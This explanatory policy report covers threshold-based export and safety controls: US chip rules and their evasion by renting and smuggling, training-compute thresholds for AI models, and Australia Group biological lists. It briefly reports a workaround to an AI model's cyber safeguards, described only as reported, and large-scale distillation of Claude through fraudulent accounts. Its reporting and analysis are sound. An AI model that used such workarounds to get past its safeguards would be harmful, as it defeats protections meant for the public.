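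The government said in July that it would grant licences after all, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15% of the revenue. By then the Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip and had questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October. The chip's TPP remained 2,368 over the six months in which it went from needing no licence to being unavailable, and then to being available but mostly unwanted.

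President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell a much stronger chip, the H200, to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into regulations in January. The H200 still needs a licence because the 4,800 TPP threshold did not change. However, officials now review applications case by case, rather than with a presumption of refusal, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

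The rule names two chips as examples, and they fit the numbers very differently:

| Chip | TPP | Share of the limit | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 99.6% | 6,000 | 92% |

Limits of 16,000 for TPP and 5,000 GB/s for memory bandwidth would have been high enough to include the H200. As with the later computer limits, officials seem to have started from a product already on the market, in this case the MI325X from Nvidia's American rival AMD, and rounded up. The rule gives no military or scientific reason for setting the TPP limit at 21,000. Nvidia's next-generation B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and memory bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s.

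The new memory bandwidth measure is harder to avoid than the old measure of connection speed. It covers all memory that the chip reads, whether or not that memory is in the same package. If a manufacturer leaves a link to memory out of the connection speed, that link must count towards memory bandwidth. Exporters must also declare the connection speed, but the rule does not limit it.

The exporter must also show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The buyer may not be a military user or give military users remote access. The total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed half the total that American customers have received. This last condition is a threshold for total quantity. 3A090 itself has none, so it does not limit how many uncontrolled chips a buyer can get.

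The January rule is hard to reconcile with the decision of the previous April. The H200 at least matches the H20 in memory bandwidth and connection speed, the features for which the government had restricted the H20, and has 6.7 times its TPP. The bureau said the change would help preserve American leadership in AI. This commercial and strategic argument does not depend on the chip having become less useful to an army.

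### Renting chips in other countries

TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced Nvidia chips could still rent time on them. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from a Washington law firm, explains that BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export.

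The rules were stricter on owning chips than on renting them. Since November 2023 a company headquartered in China has needed a licence to receive advanced chips even outside China, which the bureau restated in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. A Chinese company therefore needed a licence to install H100s in its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company. The bureau had acknowledged the problem in 2023, when it asked cloud providers how to regulate it.

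Three years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is located in one of those countries. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for an export control.

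"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* converts this to roughly 750 H100s or 330 B200s. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. The same training would take about 150 days on 758 H100s, the most that fit under the limit. The threshold therefore stops a Chinese company from renting enough chips to train a leading model of 2026, but a company willing to wait could still match the leading Chinese model of 2024.

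The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that are "linked", meaning that they share resources and work as one system. A customer could try to rent 700 H100s at each of five unlinked sites. This would be a poor substitute for 3,500 chips in one place when training a model, because the sites could not exchange results quickly enough, but it would work almost as well for running a finished model, because each site can serve different users independently. The aggregate limit therefore restricts training more effectively than use, although the bureau says it aims to restrict both.

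Several provisions deal with evasion:

- The duty to get a licence also falls on a data centre that bought its chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese ones.
- Installing the chips in a foreign-made server does not remove them from the control, however small a part of its value they are.
- Selling through an intermediary counts, for example when a cloud reseller trains a model for a Chinese company.

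Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, but according to TechPowerUp, systems that generate text, images, video or code do not qualify. The exemption depends on what a system does, which a supplier cannot check by looking at the chips because both kinds of system use the same ones.

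The January and November rules set oddly different limits on Chinese access to computing power. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American customers, the 50% cap would let it apply to send half a million to China, with a total TPP of about 7.9 billion. That is some 660 times the 12 million TPP that a data centre in a foreign country such as Malaysia may rent to Chinese companies without a licence. The exports to China would need government approval, as would renting out more than 12 million TPP, and officials may refuse either.

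### Smuggling

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a June 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody counts smuggled goods, so the researchers had to work from press reports, court cases and online offers. If most of the chips were as fast as an H100, 140,000 of them would have about as much combined TPP as all the H20s that Nvidia legally sold to China that year.

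Individual cases are better documented. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty to their part in a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. The announcement came the same day as the president's decision to allow H200 sales to China. In July 2025 the Financial Times had reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the H20 ban.

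Other chips may pass through companies that look like ordinary customers. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The November rule therefore requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which it describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports.

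Sanctioned companies can also obtain components that a factory made for another customer, instead of Nvidia chips. In 2024, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese chip designer Sophgo after a component it had made for Sophgo was found in an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions. A factory cannot easily tell from a design who will use the chip, or confirm the TPP that a customer states. Since early 2025, US rules have required factories to presume that an advanced chip belongs in 3A090.a unless certain evidence shows otherwise. The November rule narrows the evidence that some designers can use.

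These cases are failures of what the Wassenaar criteria call controllability. They don't show a fault in TPP as a measure, because the smuggled chips were clearly above the threshold. An H100 is about the size of a paperback, is worth tens of thousands of dollars and works just as well after three resales, whereas a 1990s supercomputer filled a room and needed its manufacturer's engineers to keep it running.

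### How far the controls slowed Chinese developers

Critics and supporters of the chip controls both cite DeepSeek's V3 more than any other case. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, and it performed about as well as the best American models of a few months earlier. Critics took this as proof that the controls had failed. Supporters answered that the H800 had been legal when Nvidia sold it, so the episode showed only that the 2022 threshold was badly drawn. The supporters are right, but their answer also implies that one badly drawn threshold can matter for years, because the chips keep working after the rule changes.

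DeepSeek's own account supports the view that the restrictions hindered the company. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication, which left fewer for calculation, and wrote special software to keep data moving. Some of this would have been necessary on an H100 as well. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. He had little reason to exaggerate the success of a policy aimed at companies like his, though he might have wanted to make his engineers' achievement look greater.

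Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's latest chips had been renting computing power overseas instead, TechPowerUp reports. Until November 2026, the limits on shipments therefore probably restricted them less than one would expect from the cut-offs alone.

The most prominent critic has been Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, while Chinese rivals had gained customers and government support. Nvidia had an obvious interest in selling more chips, but others with a less direct interest had raised the same concern. One commenter, whom the Bureau of Industry and Security answered in 2023, warned that the rules had already given China's own suppliers of chipmaking materials a significant boost. The bureau accepted that Chinese companies might try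 to fill the gap and said it had chosen items that China could not yet make.

Huawei's progress makes that last claim harder to defend for the chips themselves. Its Ascend 910C, which reached customers in 2025, reportedly performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of roughly 12,500. Under the two-bound method that Goodman and colleagues applied to computers, a limit of 4,800 would now be too low, since China can produce a chip with more than twice that TPP. But that method is based on how fast a machine the other side can get, and for AI the number of machines matters more. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia makes millions. The US separately controls chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, which has had its own paragraph in 3A090 since December 2024, to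 keep Huawei's output low.

People who disagree about whether the controls have worked often have different aims in mind. The controls have not prevented Chinese companies from building advanced AI models, but they have probably left those companies with less computing power than they would otherwise have, because companies would not smuggle chips or rent them through intermediaries if they could buy them. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without the controls. The shortage of chips may also have pushed Chinese engineers towards more efficient methods, which would offset part of the lost computing power.

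For its first three years, the policy also depended on leaving the threshold unchanged. A commenter told the bureau in 2023 that the pressure on China would grow over time, as chips made elsewhere outpaced those Chinese developers could get. The government had said that it wanted "as large a lead as possible", rather than to stay a couple of generations ahead as it had before. The licence threshold has remained at 4,800 while the fastest chips have gone from about 5,000 to more than 36,000. By contrast, officials had raised the limit for whole computers as the market advanced. The review limit of 21,000 is a partial return to the older approach, since it lets officials approve chips one generation behind the B200.

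## AI models: thresholds by training compute

Limits on chips affect who can train a powerful AI model, but they don't stop anyone who obtains a finished model's weights from copying and running it. In January 2025 the US government therefore added model weights to the Commerce Control List, as entry 4E091. It covered the weights of closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights private, if training took $10^{26}$ or more operations. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, a law firm's summary, describes this as the first export control on weights. The entry was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which also widened the licence requirements for chips.

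The government never enforced the entry. The European Union and California, however, have laws in force that use training compute in a similar way.

### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate is

$$C = 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (weights) and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. The text of 4E091 derives the formula for a very simple model with one layer. To process a token, the model multiplies a number by each weight and adds the result to a total, which makes $2N$ operations. Training then works backwards from the error to find out how each weight should change. This takes another $4N$, because the computer has to calculate how the error depends on the weights and also how it depends on each layer's inputs. The total is $6N$ per token.

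For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens,

$$C = 6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}.$$

Meta released the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and reported that training it took $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. This is above the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ and below the American and Californian thresholds of $10^{26}$.

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware used. An H100 chip performs at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and developers typically achieve about 40% of that. At this rate, $10^{26}$ operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. An auditor with access to a company's electricity or cloud bills can compare this estimate with the first.

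Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the correct estimate is $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give $6 \times 10^{25}$ and wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

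### Entry 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It gave two reasons for choosing $10^{26}$. Weights of models below that level were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would not work. Government experts also agreed that the next generation of models, at $10^{26}$, would make it significantly easier to threaten national security.

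The first reason resembles the lower bound that Goodman and colleagues used for computers, since it is based on what foreigners could get anyway. The bureau published nothing like their upper bound, and named no dangerous task that a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations could help with but a model trained with half as many could not.

Officials would normally have refused licences for destinations outside the United States and 18 allies. The bureau justified this strictness by saying that models are easy to copy, so a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent use of one. Companies from the listed countries could still keep weights in most other places if they met security standards. These included a test of how fast data could leave the system, according to AGORA's archived copy of the regulation, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). If an interface let out enough data for someone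 to extract the weights within six months, the company had to restrict it to a narrow, reviewed set of functions. For 800 gigabytes of weights, the threshold is about 50 kilobytes per second, which a popular chatbot easily exceeds.

The entry also covered models made abroad on chips subject to US controls. Companies could still sell access to a model over the internet, as long as they did not move the weights.

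Openly published weights were exempt. US export rules generally don't apply to published information, and the bureau also judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. Small companies and independent safety researchers could use them, and no open model was known to have passed $10^{26}$. But a developer that needed a licence to send its weights to one company in Brazil could legally publish them for the whole world, including China. The main deterrent was commercial, since publishing the weights would give away the developer's most valuable asset.

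The line was supposed to rise as open models improved, because nobody has a reason to steal a closed model that is worse than a free one. Let $K_t$ be the number of operations needed at time $t$, with the most efficient published methods, to match the best open model on a set of widely used benchmarks. The line was then

$$T_t = \max\left(10^{26},\ \max_{s \le t} K_s\right).$$

The inner maximum is included because, under the rule, the number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". If someone had published a model that took $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations to match, the threshold would have doubled and stayed there.

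This mechanism would probably have done little at first. DeepSeek had just published V3, one of the best open models of the time, and described how to train it with $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. $K$ was therefore far below $10^{26}$, and the threshold would not have moved until open models improved a great deal. The legal text also didn't quite match the bureau's stated intent, which was to exempt any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The text compared training operations rather than ability, so an inefficient developer that used $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train a mediocre model would still have needed a licence.

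### The repeal, and a control on two named models

The bureau abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The announcement did not discuss the $10^{26}$ threshold or the control on weights. By then, at least one model had probably exceeded the threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of xAI's Grok 3, released that February, was several times $10^{26}$.

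Formal repeal took another year and a half. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security submitted a final rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. In May, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, although officials had orders not to enforce it. The bureau planned to finish the repeal by September, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Gayed's investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) reports that the bureau repealed the rule in November, alongside its new restrictions on renting chips. The bureau announced those restrictions as a measure on chips and servers and mentioned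 no replacement for 4E091.

Meanwhile, the government had controlled two AI models without using a compute threshold. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that another company had reportedly warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that an official also blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns.

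Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the government exempted certain trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5. Four days later it lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

Unlike 4E091, the letter treated answering a foreigner's questions over the internet as an export. This departed from the bureau's earlier advice on remote access, and Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering a bill to let the bureau regulate such access. A customer with staff in Canada sued. The letter gave other developers little guidance because it named products without stating a level of ability, much like the secret list of supercomputers in 1984. Mayer Brown suggested the bureau could instead publish technical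 parameters in a temporary category of the control list, so that companies would know which models it was worried about.

### Compute as a filter in Europe and California

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will, and may then argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also change the threshold, or designate a model below it using criteria such as test results and the number of users.

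California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts). The law requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework.

| Measure | Line | What happens above it | Can a weak model escape? |
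|---|---|---|---|
| US entry 4E091 (repealed) | $10^{26}$ | Exporting the weights needs a licence | Only if the line rises above its compute |
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | Notification, evaluation and risk reduction | Yes, if the Commission accepts the developer's case |
| California SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | Safety framework and reports, for large companies | No, but the company decides what its framework requires |

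The European and Californian laws use compute mainly to select which models should be examined for danger. 4E091 instead defined danger by compute, so a model trained with $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ operations was controlled even if tests showed that it could not help anyone carry out an attack.

A filter can tolerate many false alarms because each leads only to some paperwork and testing, whereas a false alarm under an export ban blocks a sale. Misses are equally harmful in both cases, since a dangerous model that falls below a filter's threshold may never be examined further. This is an argument for setting the threshold low, as the EU did.

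In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed duties and liability on developers of models that used more than $10^{26}$ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. He objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which used the same compute threshold but imposed lighter duties.

### The case for compute

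Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the fullest case for training-compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute is the best available first filter for general-purpose models because it is measurable, it correlates with capability, and outsiders can verify a developer's figure. But they say regulators should not choose safeguards based on compute alone.

The greatest practical advantage of a compute threshold is probably that a regulator can know months in advance that a model will cross it, because developers set a compute budget before they start training. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test. Because compute is expensive, the threshold also excludes universities and small companies without a separate exemption. And a developer can make a model perform badly on a test more easily than it can hide tens of thousands of chips.

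The link with capability has good evidence behind it, up to a point. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and measured how well each predicted the next token. From their fitted formula, if a developer divides its compute sensibly between parameters and data, the avoidable part of the prediction error falls roughly as

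$$C^{-0.15}.$$

Ten times the compute removes about 30% of a model's reducible prediction error. This error falls smoothly, with no abrupt change at $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$ operations, and the relationship holds for one way of building and training models. Prediction error also doesn't directly measure a model's ability to help a terrorist.

### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. If so, an ability that took $10^{26}$ operations in January 2025 takes

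$$10^{26} \times 2^{-23/8} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{25}$$

in December 2026. The range runs from about $4 \times 10^{24}$ to $3 \times 10^{25}$. A line that stays at $10^{26}$ thus lets through models with the abilities it was meant to catch. V3 shows how fast this can happen: by DeepSeek's tests it outperformed Llama 3.1 on most benchmarks, five months later and with less than a tenth of the compute.

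Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, concluded in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. One of her examples is Falcon, a 180-billion-parameter model that far smaller models soon outperformed. She recommended that regulators replace fixed thresholds with ones that change with the models being released, and combine compute with other measures of risk.

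Pilz, Heim and Brown offered a partial answer in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Better algorithms also help the richest developers, so new abilities still tend to appear first in the largest models. A threshold that covers those models gives governments some warning before the abilities spread. The decay may also be slower for small models than Ho and colleagues' average suggests. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested the main improvements of 2012 to 2023 at small scale and could explain an efficiency gain of less than 100-fold, compared with 22,000-fold in the earlier estimate. Much of the difference came from methods that improve efficiency mainly in large models.

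Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall depends on the danger it is meant to catch. If the danger is a fixed ability, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. If the danger is whatever the newest models turn out to be able to do, the threshold should rise with their training compute. A threshold that stays the same gets worse at catching a fixed ability each year, and it covers more and more models that are no longer new. Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that by the end of 2028 between 103 and 306 models will have passed $10^{25}$ FLOP, and between 45 and 148 will have passed $10^{26}$ FLOP. A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run to date would catch only about 15 new models a year. The threshold in 4E091 could only rise, which suited its focus on foreign availability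 but would have made it steadily worse at catching a fixed ability.

### Reasoning at the time of use

A model can also do better by using more compute to answer each question, which measures of training compute don't include. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its o1 model solved 74% of the problems in a mathematics competition for strong school students with one try at each. The score rose to 93% when the company used the same weights to generate a thousand answers to each problem and a scoring program to choose among them.

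The extra computing is tiny compared with training. Producing a token takes about $2N$ operations, so for a model like V3, generating a thousand answers of 10,000 tokens each takes about $7 \times 10^{17}$ operations in total, less than a four-millionth of the number used to train it.

All three measures include the compute used to teach a model to reason at length, but this can be a small amount. DeepSeek turned V3 into its reasoning model R1 with about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5% of what V3 had needed, and the score on the same competition rose from 39% to 80%. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, so a ranking by training compute would put GPT-5 lower, even though it was released about six months later and was better at most reasoning tasks.

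The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if a model's abilities come to depend on heavy computing at the time of use, a thief who steals the weights will also need the chips to run them, so controls on weights will matter less. But he also thought that rapid growth in computing at the time of use would derail governance based on training-compute thresholds. The need for chips is a real obstacle to someone who wants to run thousands of automated hackers, but hardly to someone who needs a few good answers. These changes weaken the case for 4E091 more than Heim and Koessler's case for using training compute as a filter, because a filter only has to select models for testing, and testers can then let a model reason for as long as an attacker would.

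### Distillation and specialised models

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of a more capable one, the teacher. DeepSeek's R1 paper compared distillation with large-scale reinforcement learning, starting from a 32-billion-parameter model made by Alibaba. The model scored 47% on the mathematics competition after reinforcement learning and 73% after training on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1. Even if the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass through them would have taken only about $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or 0.015% of $10^{25}$.

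4E091 had a rule for models trained on another model's output. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model (the teacher), the developer had to add the operations that generated the data to the model's total. If the teacher's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train the teacher. A model trained with $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, mostly on the unpublished output of a closed-weight teacher trained with $2 \times 10^{26}$, would therefore have counted as at least $2.3 \times 10^{26}$.

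But the 10% condition would not have covered DeepSeek's method. Alibaba had already trained the student on about 18 trillion tokens, which took about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, so the distillation made up about 0.04% of the total training compute. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a different test, which covered students of frontier models if the distillation cost more than $5 million, but it would not have covered DeepSeek's method either.

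Compute thresholds can still give early warning of what a student model can do, because its teacher has to be trained first. If the teacher crossed the threshold and a regulator examined it, the student should bring few surprises. But thresholds don't help a government keep an ability from a rival, because the rival can train a student that has much of the ability without the teacher's weights leaving the country. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. 4E091 did not restrict that kind of access.

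Specialised biology models are a harder case because they do not need a large teacher model. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, was trained on DNA sequences instead of text. It has 40 billion parameters, and training it on 9.3 trillion DNA letters took about $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, less than a quarter of the European threshold. Later that year, researchers used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. These viruses do not infect people, and the developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data. But the work shows how much a model well below the threshold can do in one field.

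Heim and Koessler limit their argument to general-purpose models, so Evo 2 is not a counterexample. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI introduced the $10^{26}$ threshold to American policy. It also set a separate threshold of $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and Evo 2's training compute was about twenty times that. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and neither 4E091 nor SB 53 has a separate threshold for biological models. Even the $10^{23}$ threshold is a rough guide, because a model's usefulness to an attacker depends heavily on which organisms are in its training data.

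### Ways round the line

A developer could try to stay below a threshold by dividing a large training run into smaller ones. Researchers at Meta showed in 2024 that a developer can train copies of a model on separate subjects, such as mathematics and programming, and then combine them into one model. Four runs of $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations would each fall short of $10^{26}$, but together they reach $1.2 \times 10^{26}$. Under the laws, all the training behind the finished model counts toward the threshold.

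Compute thresholds are harder to apply when companies divide the training between them. SB 53 covers a developer only if it has used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations and sells it to another, which adds $2 \times 10^{25}$. The model's total exceeds the threshold, but each company could argue that its own share does not.

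Developers also have some leeway in counting operations. The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept estimates that, in the developer's best judgement, are within 30% of the true figure. A company whose model took $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations could in good faith report $9.3 \times 10^{24}$ and stay below the presumption threshold. The EU counts only floating-point operations, while SB 53 also includes integer ones. Using lower-precision numbers does not reduce the count. An 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one, unlike in the chip rules, where bit length is part of the score.

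Developers have the most room to stay below the thresholds when they modify an existing model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that changes someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The 5% that turned V3 into R1 would be far below that. 4E091 exempted models built on published weights unless the extra training exceeded both $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations and a quarter of $K$. (The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the first figure as $2 \times 10^{25}$ in its explanation of the rule.) A company could therefore have taken V3, used seven times its original training compute to improve it, kept the result private and exported the weights without a licence.

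## Biological agents and equipment: thresholds by name and size

Pathogens have no single measure of danger comparable to a chip's processing performance. The harm an organism can do depends on its strain, whom it infects and which treatments exist, and nobody can calculate that from a specification. Governments therefore control biological materials mostly by name. The Australia Group, an informal forum of 42 countries and the European Union, agrees on the list, and its members require licences to export anything on it. According to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Update to the Australia Group's Common Control List*, members should refuse a licence if they are concerned that the item might go to a weapons programme. Russia does not belong to the group, so it cannot block additions as it has at Wassenaar.

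### Pathogens and toxins by name

The Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) has 57 entries for viruses, 22 for bacteria, two for fungi and 22 for toxins. They include the Ebola viruses, the plague bacterium, ricin, and livestock diseases such as foot-and-mouth. A live culture of a listed organism needs an export licence whether it came from nature or was built in a laboratory from synthetic DNA. The group added 14 human pathogens to the list at a single meeting in June 2003, as Yang reported in *Australia Group Adds 14 Pathogens to Control List*, and removed one virus in March 2026.

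Controls that list organisms by name are easy to enforce. Exporters normally know what is in a vial, a laboratory can check by sequencing the DNA, and officials in Canberra and Ottawa will agree on whether the organism is on the list. None of them has to judge how dangerous the shipment is, because experts made that judgement when they chose which organisms to list.

Species names are often too broad, so the list's notes narrow some of them. The list covers bird flu viruses only if they are highly pathogenic under animal-health rules set by other bodies. It covers only those strains of the bacterium *Clostridium perfringens* that produce a particular toxin, so food-testing laboratories can still exchange the others. The notes also exempt vaccines and authorised medicines that contain botulinum toxin.

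A single name on a control list can cover strains that differ greatly in how dangerous they are. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Later genetic tests matched the bacteria to a strain that vets use to vaccinate animals. Unless it is in a licensed vaccine, a live culture of that strain falls under the same entry as a deadly one. The cult had a listed organism and wanted to kill people, but it lacked a dangerous strain and the skill to recognise one.

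A dangerous organism may also be missing from the list because nobody has discovered it yet or because governments could not control it. Past weapons programmes acquired the tetanus bacterium, for example, but the group puts it on a separate warning list because it is found everywhere. The buyer's intent matters only when officials decide on a licence.

### Genes by their relation to a listed organism

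The group defines controlled genes by the organism they come from rather than listing them one by one. Any gene specific to a listed virus needs a licence. Bacteria and fungi have thousands of genes, most with ordinary functions such as digesting sugar, so a gene specific to a listed bacterium or fungus needs a licence only if it is a significant hazard in itself or can "endow or enhance pathogenicity", which means making another organism easier to use for deliberately causing disease or death.

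The second test concerns what a gene does, but it applies only to genes from listed organisms, so it can only narrow the controls. A gene from an unlisted bacterium needs no licence even if it has the same effect as a controlled gene, unless it codes for a listed toxin.

### Equipment by size

The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) covers fermenters (tanks for growing micro-organisms) that hold 20 litres or more. The limit was once 100 litres, according to the *List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment for Export Control* (1998), a US government fact sheet. The group lowered it in 2002.

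Volume is a proxy for the quantity of an agent that someone could produce, and quantity matters more for some agents than for others. The scale of an attack with a toxin depends on how much the attacker has, because a toxin does not multiply in its victims. The initial quantity matters much less for a contagious virus, which spreads by itself.

The limit applies to each fermenter separately, like the old limits on computers, and it has the same weakness. Five 19-litre fermenters hold 95 litres in total, and none of them needs a licence under the list. The group proposes that governments ask industry to watch for bulk orders of smaller fermenters and for designs that combine them, but this advice does not change the threshold.

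Some equipment also has an upper limit. Freeze-dryers need a licence if they can collect at least 10 kilograms of ice a day but less than 1,000, presumably because the food industry uses the largest machines. The range describes the kind of machine a weapons programme would want, and a larger machine is not necessarily more dangerous.

The list also covers machines designed to make continuous DNA strands of more than 500 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code). In 2021 the group added software for these machines that can design and build working genetic elements from digital data, and the United States adopted the change that October (Visual Compliance, *Commerce Control List Expansion of Controls on Certain Biological Equipment Software*, 2021).

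### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Most researchers who need a piece of DNA send its sequence as a computer file to a company that makes it. They can thus obtain a gene of a listed virus without importing the virus. To prevent misuse, many companies first compare each order with a database of "sequences of concern." The export lists helped define those sequences. The screening guidance in the Federal Register (2023) cites both the US government's domestic list of dangerous pathogens and the Commerce Control List.

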